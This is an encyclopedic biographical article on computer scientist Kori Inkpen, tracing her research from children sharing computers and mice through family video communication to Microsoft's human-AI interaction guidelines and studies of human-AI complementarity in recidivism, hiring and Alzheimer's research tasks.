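# Kori Inkpen: from children's computing to human-AI collaboration

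## How did Kori Inkpen come to study people sharing computers?

Kori Inkpen is a Canadian computer scientist who studies how people work together through computers and, since about 2018, how people work with artificial intelligence. Her field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. Much of her work belongs to computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the branch of HCI that studies how technology helps groups work together. She earned her first degree at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1992 and her doctorate at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver in 1997. After postdoctoral research at the University of Washington, she taught at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia from 1998 to 2001, then returned to Dalhousie to teach until 2007. She joined Microsoft Research in 2008 and is now a Partner Research Manager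 there, according to Microsoft Research's *Kori Inkpen*.

### A games project and three mentors

Inkpen began a master's degree at UBC in 1992 and had second thoughts about graduate school in her first year. She had thought computer science was programming, plus technical subjects such as graphics, databases and networks. In *A Conversation with the CHCCS 2017 Achievement Award Winner*, an interview for a career award, Inkpen (2017) recalled that she changed her mind after meeting Maria Klawe, a UBC computer scientist who was starting a project called Electronic Games for Education in Math and Science (E-GEMS). The project let her combine computing with her love of working with children, and it was her first contact with HCI.

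E-GEMS brought together scientists, educators, classroom teachers and commercial game developers. Its funders included Canada's research council for science and engineering, the Province of British Columbia, Electronic Arts and Apple Canada. The team hoped electronic games would help more children enjoy mathematics and science, and concentrated on grades 4 to 8. McGrenere, Inkpen and colleagues explained in *Experimental Design* (1996), a plan for one of the project's later studies, that children, especially girls, tend to lose interest in the two subjects at about that age.

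In the summer of 1993 Inkpen spent two months watching children play video games at Science World, an interactive science museum in Vancouver. *We Have Never-Forgetful Flowers In Our Garden* (1993), by Inkpen, Upitis and colleagues, came out of that summer and examines how girls respond to electronic games. Inkpen wrote the first draft, which she remembers as "horrible". Rena Upitis, an education researcher at Queen's University in Ontario, then sat beside her in her basement apartment and they rewrote it together. Inkpen later sat and rewrote drafts with most of her own graduate students. Kellogg Booth, who supervised her doctorate with Klawe and conducted the 2017 interview, taught her that any piece of work can yield a publication if its author looks hard enough for what is new in it.

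Inkpen also found a research question at the museum. Children gathered around the machines in groups and often seemed to do better that way. Sometimes, during a single-player game, a child waiting for a turn held the inactive controller. Inkpen and her colleagues wondered why anyone would hold a device that had no effect on the game, and whether a working second device would change how children played together. Unlike video games, which often came with several controllers, computer games seldom came with more than one mouse.

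### One computer or two

The first experiment examined whether children should share a computer at all. Schools were buying computers quickly at the time, and every pupil seemed likely to have one soon. In *Cooperative Learning in the Classroom*, Inkpen, Booth and colleagues (1994) described a study of 52 girls and 52 boys in grades 4 to 6 at a Vancouver school in an upper-middle-class neighbourhood. The children played *The Incredible Machine*, a commercial puzzle game in which the player uses ropes, pulleys, balls and cats to complete a comic contraption that performs a set task, such as shooting a basketball through a hoop. None had played it before. They had a manual but no instruction, and could play for up to thirty minutes.

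Sixteen children played alone. The other 88 played in 44 pairs, each with two girls, two boys, or a girl and a boy. Half the pairs shared one computer with one mouse, and half had two computers side by side. The researchers counted the puzzles each child completed. For the pairs with one mouse, they also counted how often the children asked for it, exchanged it or refused a request for it.

Girls completed an average of 2.19 puzzles when they shared a computer, 1.88 when they played alone, and 0.59 when they each had their own computer. The gap between sharing and using separate computers was statistically significant, meaning chance alone was unlikely to have produced it. Boys averaged 2.33 when sharing, 2.29 on separate computers and 1.75 alone, and none of those differences was significant. The girls on separate computers talked less about their ideas, strayed from the task more easily,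 and sometimes told each other "don't copy mine".

Two features of the scoring make these figures harder to interpret. The researchers counted pairs as sharers if they had two computers but chose to use only one. The group sizes imply that five of the 22 pairs did this, so the children partly chose their own groups. Each child in a sharing pair also received credit for everything the pair solved. This hardly affects the comparison for girls, since two girls at separate machines solved about 1.2 puzzles between them, still fewer than one sharing pair. It matters a good deal for boys, because two at separate machines solved about 4.6 between them, roughly twice as many as a pair at one machine, though some of those would have been the same puzzle solved twice.

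In pairs of boys, the child with the mouse refused to hand it over an average of 11.6 times per session, compared with 4.9 in pairs of girls. Three of the eight pairs of boys had no refusals, while three others had between 15 and 37 each. Some dominant children of both sexes lost interest whenever they did not have the mouse, and would fidget, draw or slump in their chairs.

Inkpen, Booth, Klawe and Upitis presented this work at a 1995 conference on collaborative learning, in a paper called "Playing together beats playing apart, especially for girls". The research had two phases, the first on IBM-compatible computers like those in the school study and the second, larger one on Macintoshes. The four concluded that children were more successful, and keener to play, when they shared a machine than when they sat side by side at two machines or played alone. The advantage over playing alone is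 less certain, because the 1994 report found no significant difference between sharing a machine and playing alone for either sex.

### Give and take

Sharing a computer helped but sharing a mouse caused fights, so a second mouse was an obvious next step. Inkpen, Booth and colleagues (1995) tested the idea at Science World in August 1994 and reported the experiment in *Give and Take*, a short paper that was Inkpen's first at CHI, a major HCI conference. In the experiment, 66 girls and 66 boys aged 9 to 13 played the same game in same-sex pairs. Each child had a mouse, but the screen had one cursor, and only one mouse could move it at a time. The left button played the game and the right button passed control. Under the "give" protocol, only the child in control could hand it over, while under the "take" protocol, either child could seize it at any moment.

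Girls solved the most puzzles with give, significantly more than girls who had shared a single mouse. Boys solved the most with take, but not significantly more than boys who had shared a single mouse. The team counted the difference between boys using take and boys using give as significant, although its p-value (p < .06) narrowly missed the usual threshold of .05. Control changed hands about 30 times a session in every group except boys using take, who averaged 46. Struggles over the mouse seemed rarer. Under give, an active child would sometimes notice a partner losing interest, say "Here, you try now" and pass control, which brought the partner back to the puzzle.

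The single-mouse figures came from the earlier study, so the team was comparing children who had played at different times. In their 1996 plan, McGrenere and colleagues pointed out other problems with the team's work. Visitors to a science museum who had volunteered, or whose parents had encouraged them, might not resemble other children. Each condition needed 17 or more pairs for a reasonable chance of detecting effects of the size they were seeing, and the two earlier studies had about ten or fewer. Their most serious objection was that a pair's puzzle count did not measure what either child had learned, and nobody had tested the children separately afterwards.

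They ran the improved study in May and June 1996 with 126 girls and 126 boys from four elementary schools on Vancouver's East Side. *The Effect of Turn-Taking Protocols on Children’s Learning in Mouse-Driven Collaborative Environments* (Inkpen, McGrenere and colleagues, 1997) reports the results. Each child first practised the game's controls and then played for 25 minutes with a partner of the same sex, using one shared mouse, two mice with the give protocol, or two mice with the take protocol. One to three days later, every child played alone for another 25 minutes. The table shows how the partners divided control in the first session, with the child who had less time listed first.

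| | One shared mouse | Two mice, give | Two mice, take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls: division of mouse time | 30% / 70% | 33% / 67% | 30% / 70% |
| Girls: exchanges of control | 13 | 25 | 29 |
| Boys: division of mouse time | 24% / 76% | 33% / 67% | 38% / 62% |
| Boys: exchanges of control | 18 | 22 | 46 |

Boys who had held the mouse longer solved more puzzles when they later played alone. The correlation was .30, so mouse time accounted for about 9% of the variation among them. This could be because the better player in each pair took over, but the researchers had two findings that partly countered that explanation. Earlier experience with electronic games did not predict who controlled the mouse, and in the take condition, where boys divided control most evenly, the partners' later scores did not differ significantly.

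For girls, time controlling the mouse had no relation to later performance. They did best in both sessions with "give", and the team suspected that being handed control without asking for it prompted a quiet partner to offer ideas. Inkpen and colleagues concluded that software meant to suit both sexes may have to offer more than one way of taking turns. They added that the pattern did not hold for every girl or every boy, and that two class periods were too short to show what children would do once they were used to the arrangement.

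### Clicking and dragging

Before the 1996 experiment, an accident had led Inkpen to study the game's interface as well. When the team moved from IBM-compatible machines to Macintoshes for the second phase of "Playing together", many children struggled, and girls in particular solved fewer puzzles. The two versions of *The Incredible Machine* looked identical, but players on the IBM-compatible version clicked once to pick up an object and again to put it down, while players on the Macintosh had to hold the button down and drag.

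The difference mattered most when a child made a mistake. In *Drag-and-Drop versus Point-and-Click Mouse Interaction Styles for Children* (2001), Inkpen explained that if a child clicked to place an object on an occupied spot, the object stayed attached to the cursor and the child could try again. If the child dragged the object there and dropped it, it went back to the parts bin and the child had to start over. Mistakes with ropes and elastics set the child back further, because these objects needed two attachments and an error on the second also undid the first.

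Inkpen watched 189 girls aged 9 to 13 play one of the two versions at Science World in August 1995. Those who had to drag solved significantly fewer puzzles and were less motivated than those who used point-and-click. She studied only girls because time at the museum was short and girls had shown the most difficulty. The groups were uneven, with 155 girls on the Macintosh and 34 on the other computer, and assignment was random only when both computers were free. For a second experiment, she put both styles into software modelled on the game, which removed most of the other differences between the versions. Children were faster with point-and-click, made fewer errors and preferred it.

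These three strands make up her thesis, *Adapting the Human-Computer Interface to Support Collaborative Learning Environments for Children* (1997). Some biographies leave "for Children" off the title, but UBC's library and her former laboratory both include it. The thesis is 226 pages long and covers first the social arrangement (how many children to a computer), then the hardware (how many mice), and then the details of the interface, discussing differences between girls and boys throughout. Few people shared her interest at the time. During her doctorate, she organised a conference session that three people attended. One was Terry Winograd, a highly respected computer scientist, whose enthusiasm encouraged her to go on.

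### Simon Fraser

In the UBC experiments, one child always had to wait because only one mouse worked at a time. In 1997 the team was unsure whether letting both children act at once would help. It might keep both involved, or turn the puzzle into a race and remove the need to cooperate.

At Simon Fraser, Inkpen took up the question with Ho-Ching, Kuederle, Stacey Scott and Garth Shoemaker in a 1999 paper, "This is fun! We're all best friends and we're all playing". Pairs of children did a puzzle activity in three set-ups: on paper, with physical pieces they could handle together without rules about turns; on a computer with one mouse and one cursor, the normal arrangement in a school; and on a computer with a mouse for each child. The paper version shows how children collaborate without a computer, so the comparison indicates what they lose with one mouse and how much of it a second mouse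 restores. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that a second mouse can improve both performance and collaboration.

In *Towards Seamless Support of Natural Collaborative Interactions*, Scott, Shoemaker and Inkpen (2000) compared children's work in a physical medium with their work at computers. They concluded that technology should support rather than constrain the ways people already collaborate. Adding mice was one way to do this. Another was to build computers into objects people already gather around, such as whiteboards and tables.

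### Dalhousie and the "display factors" paper

After Inkpen moved to Dalhousie in 2001, tables and large screens became a main subject of her research. Her papers from these years, listed in the csauthors.net bibliography *Kori Inkpen*, include "TractorBeam" (2005), on pointing at tabletop displays from near and far, and "Direct Intentions" (2006), on how input devices affect collaboration around a table. "Direct Intentions" is close to the question of her doctorate, but with a table instead of a desktop screen. Other papers deal with privacy, particularly the incidental information a person's screen exposes to others during shared work. In 2005 she, Kirstie Hawkey and three other colleagues also published a study of what people with Alzheimer's disease and their caregivers need from technology.

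Inkpen and her former students best remember a paper they struggled to publish, "Exploring display factors that influence co-located collaboration: angle, size, number, and user arrangement". She wrote it with seven graduate students: Hawkey, Melanie Kellar, Regan Mandryk, Karen Parker, Derek Reilly, Scott and Tara Whalen. They wanted to know how the display affects the way people in one room work together.

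The team judged a rigorous controlled experiment impossible because of the four factors in the title. Even two options for each would give sixteen combinations, each needing its own groups of people, and real rooms offer many more than two options. The team made qualitative observations instead and tried to draw conclusions from those. Every major conference they tried rejected the paper, until the rejections became a running joke. It finally appeared as an extended abstract at a 2005 conference in Las Vegas, where one of the students presented it. When Inkpen looked it up in 2017, she was surprised to find that it had 60 citations.

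Inkpen blames the standards of the time. HCI seemed to her to expect "rigid, controlled studies", which she argues limited the questions researchers could ask. In her view, observation in realistic settings yields insights that a laboratory would miss, and she thinks the field has since come to accept such observation. The citations suggest that other researchers found the paper useful, but they don't show whether the reviewers were wrong about its evidence, and Inkpen does not say what the reviewers objected to. Her doctoral work gives some support to each side. Observation revealed the idle controller and the trouble with dragging, but controlled experiments were needed to establish that dragging was at fault and that a turn-taking rule that suited boys did not suit girls.

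Children proved her team's assumptions wrong so often that the researchers learned to test prototypes with people much earlier. By 2017 she was starting almost every project with this kind of exploratory observation, whether or not the project involved children.

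## What did Inkpen do at Microsoft Research, and how did the work turn to AI?

Inkpen moved to Microsoft Research in 2008. As a professor, she had explored many questions at once with her students' help, but industrial research is "very hands-on", and she could work on only a few things at a time. In return, she said in the 2017 interview, she had real data, access to product teams and their problems, and the chance to see her work appear in products.

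Working with product teams also changed her view of when to speak up. As a scientist, she had learned to share an opinion only when she had strong evidence. A team building a product has to decide "today", whether or not anyone has run the experiment, and she found that in industry "a well-founded hunch is worth a lot". She said that knowing this earlier might not have changed how she did research at a university, but it would have changed how she passed on the results, because much of what researchers learn in a project never reaches a paper. Product teams also tend to want something the researchers did a few years ago and no longer find exciting.

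Much of her work at Microsoft in these years was on video. When her team studied it in the workplace, people were reluctant to change how they worked. Friends and families were much more willing to try new technology because they wanted to stay in touch. Since then she has often begun her research with consumers, even when the technology is eventually meant for the office.

### Playing over video

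In *Video Playdate*, Yarosh, Inkpen and Brush (2010) examined whether children in different rooms could play freely together, making up their own games as they would in person. They recruited 13 pairs of friends aged 7 and 8 and had each pair try four prototypes for ten minutes each. They then coded every session for the types of play and the amount of social play.

The CNN article *Kids experiment with ‘video playdates’* (Sutter, 2010) described two of the prototypes. In one, each child held a second camera and could show a toy up close. In the other, the children shared a virtual playpen, with their toys and bodies projected onto the floor. Two boys staged battles on the shared floor, and one of them thought it better than being in the same room "because we're not hurting each other".

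The children largely managed to play together, but it was harder than playing face to face. They had trouble staying in view, holding each other's attention and keeping a common understanding of the game. Svetlana Yarosh, a Georgia Tech doctoral student and the study's first author, told Sutter that the team saw almost as much social interaction over video as in one room. Ten minutes with a new gadget is too short to show whether the children would keep playing this way. Yarosh expected video playdates to be shorter and less rich than in-person ones unless the technology improved.

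Inkpen's research on children and video led her to a broader observation about mental models, meaning users' understanding of how a system behaves and when it fails. She said her team had noticed that adults treat video as a window through which they interact with each other, while children see themselves as "inside" the screen with their friends. She did not cite a test of this difference, but she argued that designers have to build the technology differently for children. The shared floor fits the children's view well because it puts both players in one scene.

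Inkpen also worked on VideoPal, a tool for exchanging recorded video messages. In *Video Kids*, Du, Johns and colleagues (2012) followed six girls aged 9 and 10 who used it for nine weeks. The girls used it extensively even though they already saw each other often, and they wanted to share more than a "talking head".

### Watching a child's match from home

Her next study with families took video out of the house. In *Experiences2Go*, Inkpen, Taylor and colleagues (2013) wanted to let a relative attend a child's match or party remotely and chat with the adult who was there. They first ran a pilot in which four pairs of adults watched their children play Xbox games, with one adult on a sofa behind the children and the other watching on a television in the next room. When the remote adult had to switch between views of the children and the other adult, people lost track of whatever was off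 screen and were unsure who should do the switching. They generally preferred to see both views at once, with one inset in the other.

The team therefore built a prototype that sent both pictures over Skype. It was a tablet and a camcorder with a 30x zoom, mounted together on a tripod. Nine families took the prototype or an iPad running Skype, or both, to events they chose, including swimming lessons, soccer practices and a birthday party at a trout farm. The iPad was easy to carry but had no zoom and could send only one camera's view at a time.

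The prototype let a grandmother see her grandson catch a fish from across a pond, and she clapped and congratulated him. At a track meet, a father zoomed in on the far side of the field to show his wife their daughter getting into her starting blocks, which his wife had never been able to see before. The iPad suited adults who had to move around. A father chasing his 21-month-old daughter around a play centre preferred it, while his wife, watching from home, preferred the prototype's close-ups.

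Seven families tried both devices. The 12 people who stated a preference split evenly between the iPad and the prototype. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the prototype higher than the iPad for feeling that they were experiencing the activity with their partner (6.0 versus 4.8) and for how engaging it was (6.1 versus 5.1). Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in how naturally the two adults interacted was not.

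These results are fragile because there were only 12 raters, and the researchers had built one of the two devices. They said they wanted to learn which features mattered, not to find a winner. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. A family friend who watched a swimming lesson from home is listed as one of three people who didn't care whether they could see their partner, yet she said that seeing the mother's reactions and the children together made her feel she was sitting beside the mother.

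The observations are more useful than the scores. Adults at noisy events usually wore a headset to hear the person at home, which shut the children and everyone else out of the conversation. The adult at the event also controlled the camera, and several people at home wanted to pan and zoom themselves. One mother often had to ask her husband to adjust the picture. The children who shared a single mouse in Inkpen's doctoral work had much the same problem. Inkpen and colleagues concluded that designers should consider the remote viewer, the adult at the event, the children taking part, and other people nearby.

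### The 2017 award and a complaint about AI

In 2017 Inkpen became the first person working in industry to receive the Achievement Award of the Canadian Human-Computer Communications Society. Booth interviewed her for the award that April and asked about her biggest pet peeve. She answered "all the current hype surrounding AI" and said she would probably get in trouble for it.

Inkpen called AI an important research area, but argued that it needs other parts of computer science, such as systems, networking and HCI, to reach its potential. She thought too many companies were so focused on AI that they undervalued other research, some of which would matter later. She thought universities kept a better balance, though the number of jobs for people with AI skills could skew their priorities too. She advised new researchers to avoid the current hot topic and pick something that others "don't believe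 in or don't understand".

Within about a year of her 2017 interview, Inkpen was working on AI herself. In 2018 she co-wrote a study of how people and an algorithm predict whether defendants will reoffend. By early 2019 she was a Principal Researcher on Microsoft Research's AI team, interested in how people and AI could make better decisions together, particularly where the social stakes are high. In the interview she had complained that companies neglected fields such as HCI, and her AI research is consistent with that complaint because it is HCI research. She did not say then that she planned to study AI, and the interview contains no reason for the change.

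### Where is the human?

In May 2019 she took the argument for HCI to the CHI conference in Glasgow, where she helped organise a one-day workshop on bridging the gap between AI and HCI. Microsoft's *Where is the Human?* (2019), a list of conference workshops, names her first among the five organisers, with Stevie Chancellor, Munmun De Choudhury, Michael Veale and Eric Baumer.

The organisers' proposal, *Where is the Human?* (2019), said that AI systems could fail, disadvantage marginalised groups and be too opaque to challenge, and that HCI had been "only a quiet voice" in the debate. Machine-learning researchers had concentrated on correcting the algorithms. The organisers wanted more attention to the people who use the systems or are affected by them, who often had no part in developing them. Inkpen opened the day and led the closing discussion of next steps.

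One question on the agenda was how people and algorithms could make better decisions together than either could alone. Researchers call that result complementarity, and it is central to Inkpen's later experiments. *The Human(s) in the Loop* (Gross, Inkpen and colleagues, 2019) set out plans for a second workshop on AI and HCI, held in Cyprus that September.

### Eighteen guidelines

At the same Glasgow conference, a Microsoft team led by Saleema Amershi presented a more practical answer to the problem. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld et al., 2019) reduced more than twenty years of design advice to 18 short rules. Inkpen was the tenth of its 13 authors.

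AI makes some older rules of interface design hard to follow. One rule is that software should be consistent, but an AI feature may respond differently to the same input after an update, or from one user to the next. Another is that designers should prevent errors, but AI systems make them routinely. Advice on handling these problems was scattered across research papers, company documents and magazine articles.

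The team collected 168 candidate guidelines from these sources, and three members sorted them into 35 concepts. They cut this to 20 by removing concepts that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of AI ("establish that the bot is not human") or not particular to AI ("display output effectively"). Eleven team members then each spent an hour looking for examples of the 20 in products they chose themselves. They merged guidelines that overlapped, split those that contained an "and", and dropped some that concerned the underlying model and could not be seen in an interface. The remaining 18 are grouped by when they apply: initially, during interaction, when the system is wrong, and over time.

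To test the 18 guidelines, the team recruited 49 designers, researchers and others with at least a year's experience in HCI. The participants examined 20 popular products, two of them from Microsoft, in ten categories such as email, web search and voice assistants. Each participant took one AI feature of one product, looked for places where it followed or violated each guideline, and rated how clearly it did so.

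Their comments on one navigation app show how the guidelines work:

- **Show contextually relevant information (Guideline 4).** The app remembered where a driver had parked and, when next opened, offered a route back to the car. The participant counted this as an application.
- **Support efficient correction (Guideline 9).** If the app had the wrong parking spot, the user could drag the marker to the right place on the map. This also counted as an application.
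- **Support efficient invocation (Guideline 7).** If the app failed to remember the car, or the user wanted it to remember where a bicycle was chained up, there was no obvious way to ask. This was a violation.
- **Make clear why the system did what it did (Guideline 11).** The app called its suggestion the "best route" without giving the criteria. This was a violation too. A competing app applied the guideline by labelling its choice the fastest route.

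The parking feature passes two of these tests and fails another, so a designer learns more from the list than from a verdict that the feature is good or bad.

Across all 20 products, participants gave 313 examples of guidelines being applied, 277 of violations and 89 that were neutral, and judged 106 times that a guideline did not apply. Guideline 11 was among the most often violated, despite the large amount of research on explaining AI. Amershi and colleagues took the examples as evidence that the guidelines are relevant to a wide range of products. They state that participants found every guideline applied or violated in every product category, but then report that nobody found an example of Guideline 10 ("Scope services when in doubt") in the social networks or of Guideline 14 ("Update and adapt cautiously") in the activity trackers.

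A bigger limitation is that the test shows only that professionals can find examples of the guidelines, not that products improve when designers follow them. Participants also earned up to $20 extra for screenshots of guidelines being applied or violated, so they had some reason to find examples instead of answering "does not apply". The team recruited them through mailing lists at one large software company, although 11 were interns from universities around the world.

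Participants also disagreed about bias. One wrote that a navigation app could not be biased "unless users are biased against fastest route". Another found a violation in a navigation app because it had no way to set a walking speed, a design that assumed users were healthy. Participants rated the guidelines on social norms and social biases as the least clear of the 18. The team concluded that a varied group of evaluators would catch more problems, and acknowledged that a system could follow both guidelines and still seriously harm someone's life or livelihood.

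After the test, the team reworded nine guidelines and asked 11 experts to compare the old and new versions. The experts preferred the new wording for eight of the nine. Five of the experts still had difficulty telling Guideline 1 (make clear what the system can do) from Guideline 2 (make clear how well it can do it).

### The guidelines in use

Microsoft advised against using the 18 guidelines as a simple checklist in its announcement, *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*. It meant them to start conversations between designers and engineers, who would have to weigh one guideline against another. The guidelines are now part of the company's Human-AI eXperience (HAX) Toolkit. The current web page, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, points teams to a library of examples and design patterns for each guideline, and to a workbook for deciding which ones to apply and how.

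For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 designers and product managers, 16 of them at Google, about a similar resource, Google's People + AI Guidebook. The interviewees used the guidebook to solve design problems, teach colleagues, get different professions to agree and win support inside their organisations. They wanted more help earlier, with choosing a problem that AI should solve. Microsoft's 18 guidelines leave the same gap, because they all concern how a system should behave once someone has decided to build it.

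The team developed the 18 guidelines before the spread of chatbots that write text on almost any subject and AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Evidence from 2026 about how well the guidelines suit these systems is mostly indirect. Some researchers still apply them directly. *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) presents a structured way of writing requests to an AI and describes it as putting many of the guidelines into practice, including "remember recent interactions".

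*What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), a study of app-store reviews, points to a different kind of problem. It cites Weisz and colleagues, who extended the guidelines to generative AI, for the view that trouble comes less from any single exchange than from repeated use. Examples include messages about usage limits, choosing a subscription tier and logging in. Seven of the 18 guidelines deal with use over time, but they cover memory, learning, feedback, settings and updates, not these frustrations. The 2019 test was also unlikely to reveal them because the team designed it to take about an hour. One participant said Guideline 14 was hard to assess in a single session.

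Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose 14 principles for agents in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* and use them to evaluate nine systems. They argue that developers should not judge agents only by how well they complete tasks on their own, because agents also influence people, adapt to them and sometimes fail them. The principles fall into almost the same four stages as the 2019 guidelines, which suggests that the older structure still works even if agents need different advice within it.

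The Microsoft team had considered some of that advice but merged or discarded it. It merged "informing the user when to take control" and "fallback to a human where appropriate" into Guideline 10, partly because its evaluators found few examples of either. This was reasonable for email filters and music recommendations, but an agent that works unsupervised for hours needs clear rules about when to hand control back. The team also rejected "Establish that the bot is not human" as too specific to one kind of AI, but it now applies to some of the most widely used AI products.

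## What did Inkpen's studies find about people deciding with an AI's advice?

Between 2018 and 2022, Inkpen and several teams published studies of how people's decisions compare and combine with an AI's. They were looking for complementarity, in which a human-AI team does better than either member alone. A team can fall short of this standard even when the AI helps. If an AI raises a doctor's accuracy from 60% to 70% but scores 80% by itself, patients would be better off without the doctor's input.

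*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives an example in which doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 in two equally common types of patient. On the first type, the doctors are off by 1 grade on average and the algorithm by 0.35. On the second, the doctors are off by 0.5 and the algorithm by 0.65. Across both types, the doctors' average error is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.5. Doctors who followed the algorithm only for the first type would have an average error of about 0.43. This is complementarity, because the combination is more accurate than the doctors or the algorithm alone. Doctors who mostly trusted themselves on the first type and the algorithm on the second would have an average error of 0.79, worse than either alone.

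If the team's error on each type of case lies between the person's and the algorithm's, the team can outperform both (complementarity) only when each is better than the other on some types. Someone also has to know when to rely on which.

### Predicting who will reoffend

Inkpen's first study of this kind used data from Dressel and Farid, who had found that online workers with little or no experience of criminal justice could predict reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score. In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018), Tan, Adebayo, Inkpen and Inkpen's Microsoft Research colleague Ece Kamar asked whether the workers and COMPAS were right about the same defendants.

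The data covered 1,000 defendants. For each one, 20 workers had read a short description and predicted whether the person would reoffend within two years. The team halved the number of "yes" votes to get a score comparable with COMPAS's ten-point scale, and treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

People and COMPAS were both right for 49.0% of the defendants and both wrong for 18.9%. Only COMPAS was right for 16.2%, and only the people for 15.9%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right for about 81% of defendants, compared with about 65% for either alone. They also tended to make different kinds of error. People correctly identified 68% of the defendants who reoffended (the true positive rate, or TPR), compared with 62% for COMPAS. COMPAS correctly identified 69% of those who did not reoffend (the true negative rate, or TNR), compared with 64% for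 people.

The team then trained models to combine the two scores for the 32% of defendants on whom the scores disagreed. It measured them by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best combination reached 0.60. A model that used the people's score and the facts about the defendant, without COMPAS, reached 0.59, and the margin of error was about 0.07.

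Both scores depended heavily on age and the number of prior offences, and the disputed defendants were similar in both. Tan and colleagues offered several possible reasons for the small gain: arrest and conviction records are an imperfect guide to who commits crimes, the workers were not experts, the available facts may not be enough to predict reoffending, and the sample was small. They hoped that judges, who know more about each defendant, would produce a larger gain.

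Later evidence suggests that the apparent tie between people and COMPAS was unusual. For *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) collected 32,250 predictions from 645 online workers. They reproduced the tie under the original conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. On one, where only 11% of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, COMPAS was 89% accurate, the same as predicting that nobody would be rearrested. People were 83% accurate if they learned the right answer after each case and 60% if they didn't.

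Lin and colleagues also gave some workers ten more risk factors, such as employment and substance use. Their statistical models ranked defendants better with this information, but the workers barely improved. This is only partial evidence against the idea that more information would make people more useful, because the algorithms had the same facts, whereas a judge may know something that the algorithm doesn't.

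### Choosing job candidates

Inkpen's two hiring studies, with Andi Peng, Besmira Nushi, Emre Kıcıman and Kamar, dealt with bias as well as accuracy. For the first, *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) recruited more than 4,900 people online. Each saw eight fictional candidates for a job and ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. The team swapped names and pronouns at random, so the candidates' qualifications could not explain a systematic preference for one gender.

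When half the candidates were women, participants showed no significant gender bias for 10 of the 14 professions, including plumbers and orthopaedic surgeons, who are overwhelmingly men. The exceptions were urologists, dermatologists, obstetrician-gynaecologists and nannies. Sixteen of 100 participants chose four women as obstetrician-gynaecologists, whereas only one or two participants would have done so by chance. Changing the proportion of women on the list did not remove that preference. Peng and colleagues did not test a real AI system, and their result concerns what a screening system should show people, not how people respond to its advice.

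They tested advice in the second study, *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), which used real biographies from the web. Participants again saw eight candidates, four from one occupation and four from another that is easy to confuse with it. For example, they had to find the four teachers in a group that also included four professors. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from a neural network, a simpler model based on word counts, or a random choice. The screen looked the same in each case.

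People working alone found 52% to 61% of the right candidates, depending on the occupation, compared with the 50% they would find by guessing. They found 61% to 70% with the neural network's advice and 66% to 75% with the word-count model's. The models alone found 78% to 89%. In all six occupations, people with a model's advice did worse than that model alone, so there was no complementarity.

When the word-count model was wrong, people followed its advice 70% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% to 66% for the neural network. It also passed on more bias. When looking for surgeons, people working alone had no significant gender gap, but with the word-count model they found men at a rate 16 percentage points higher than women, the same gap as the model's own. People working with the neural network had no significant gap in any occupation.

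Peng and colleagues suggested that people find a word-count model easier to understand and therefore trust it more. They did not test this, and participants saw only the recommendations, with no explanation. The word-count model's mistakes may simply have looked more plausible. The team also described the neural network as free of significant bias, but the paper's table marks significant gaps for paralegals, physicians and surgeons. Random advice also left a significant gap in favour of men among surgeons, so the type of model may not explain all of these differences.

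In July 2020, Inkpen gave one of three keynotes at ACM UMAP, a conference on software that adapts to its users. Her talk was titled *Does My AI Help or Hurt?* In the abstract of another talk, *When Humans and AI Collide* (2020), she wrote that in many domains AI's impact would depend on how people and AI interact. She asked whom to trust when they disagree, and what happens when either or both are biased.

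### Looking for stalled blood vessels

Her largest contribution to the question is a study of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help with Alzheimer's research. They watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood in a marked vessel is flowing or stalled. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) recruited 58 of the game's players, aged 18 to 82, for *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, which a journal published in 2023. Unlike most online workers in such experiments, these players already knew the task and cared about its purpose, and their skill varied widely.

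Each volunteer went through four stages, and half the videos in every stage showed a stall:

1. 20 practice videos without AI, with the correct answer after each.
2. 40 videos without AI or correct answers, to measure the volunteer's own skill.
3. 40 videos with the AI's recommendation, and the correct answer after each.
4. 40 videos with the AI's recommendation but no correct answers, to measure the team.

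The AI was a simulation, which let the researchers set exactly how often it was wrong. For every volunteer, it was right on 30 of the 40 videos, or 75%. Its tuning, meaning which kind of error it made more often, varied between volunteers. In this task, TPR is the share of stalled vessels identified as stalled, and TNR is the share of flowing vessels identified as flowing.

| Version of the AI | Stalls caught (of 20) | Flowing vessels cleared (of 20) | TPR | TNR |
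|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 15 | 15 | 75% | 75% |
| High TNR | 11 | 19 | 55% | 95% |
| High TPR | 19 | 11 | 95% | 55% |

The High TPR version missed one stall and raised nine false alarms. It was right 11 of the 12 times it answered "flowing", but only 19 of the 28 times it answered "stalled". A volunteer could generally accept "flowing" but needed to look hard at "stalled". The High TNR version raised one false alarm and missed nine stalls.

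The researchers sorted the volunteers into three groups by their accuracy in the second stage.

| Volunteers | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All (58) | 66% | 73% |
| Weak (16) | 51% | 67% |
| Middling (33) | 68% | 74% |
| Strong (9) | 88% | 88% |

The weak group had been doing little better than chance. Fifteen of its 16 members improved and none got worse, but as a group they remained significantly below the AI's 75% accuracy. They would have done better to accept every recommendation. The strong group was already well above the AI's accuracy and gained nothing from its advice.

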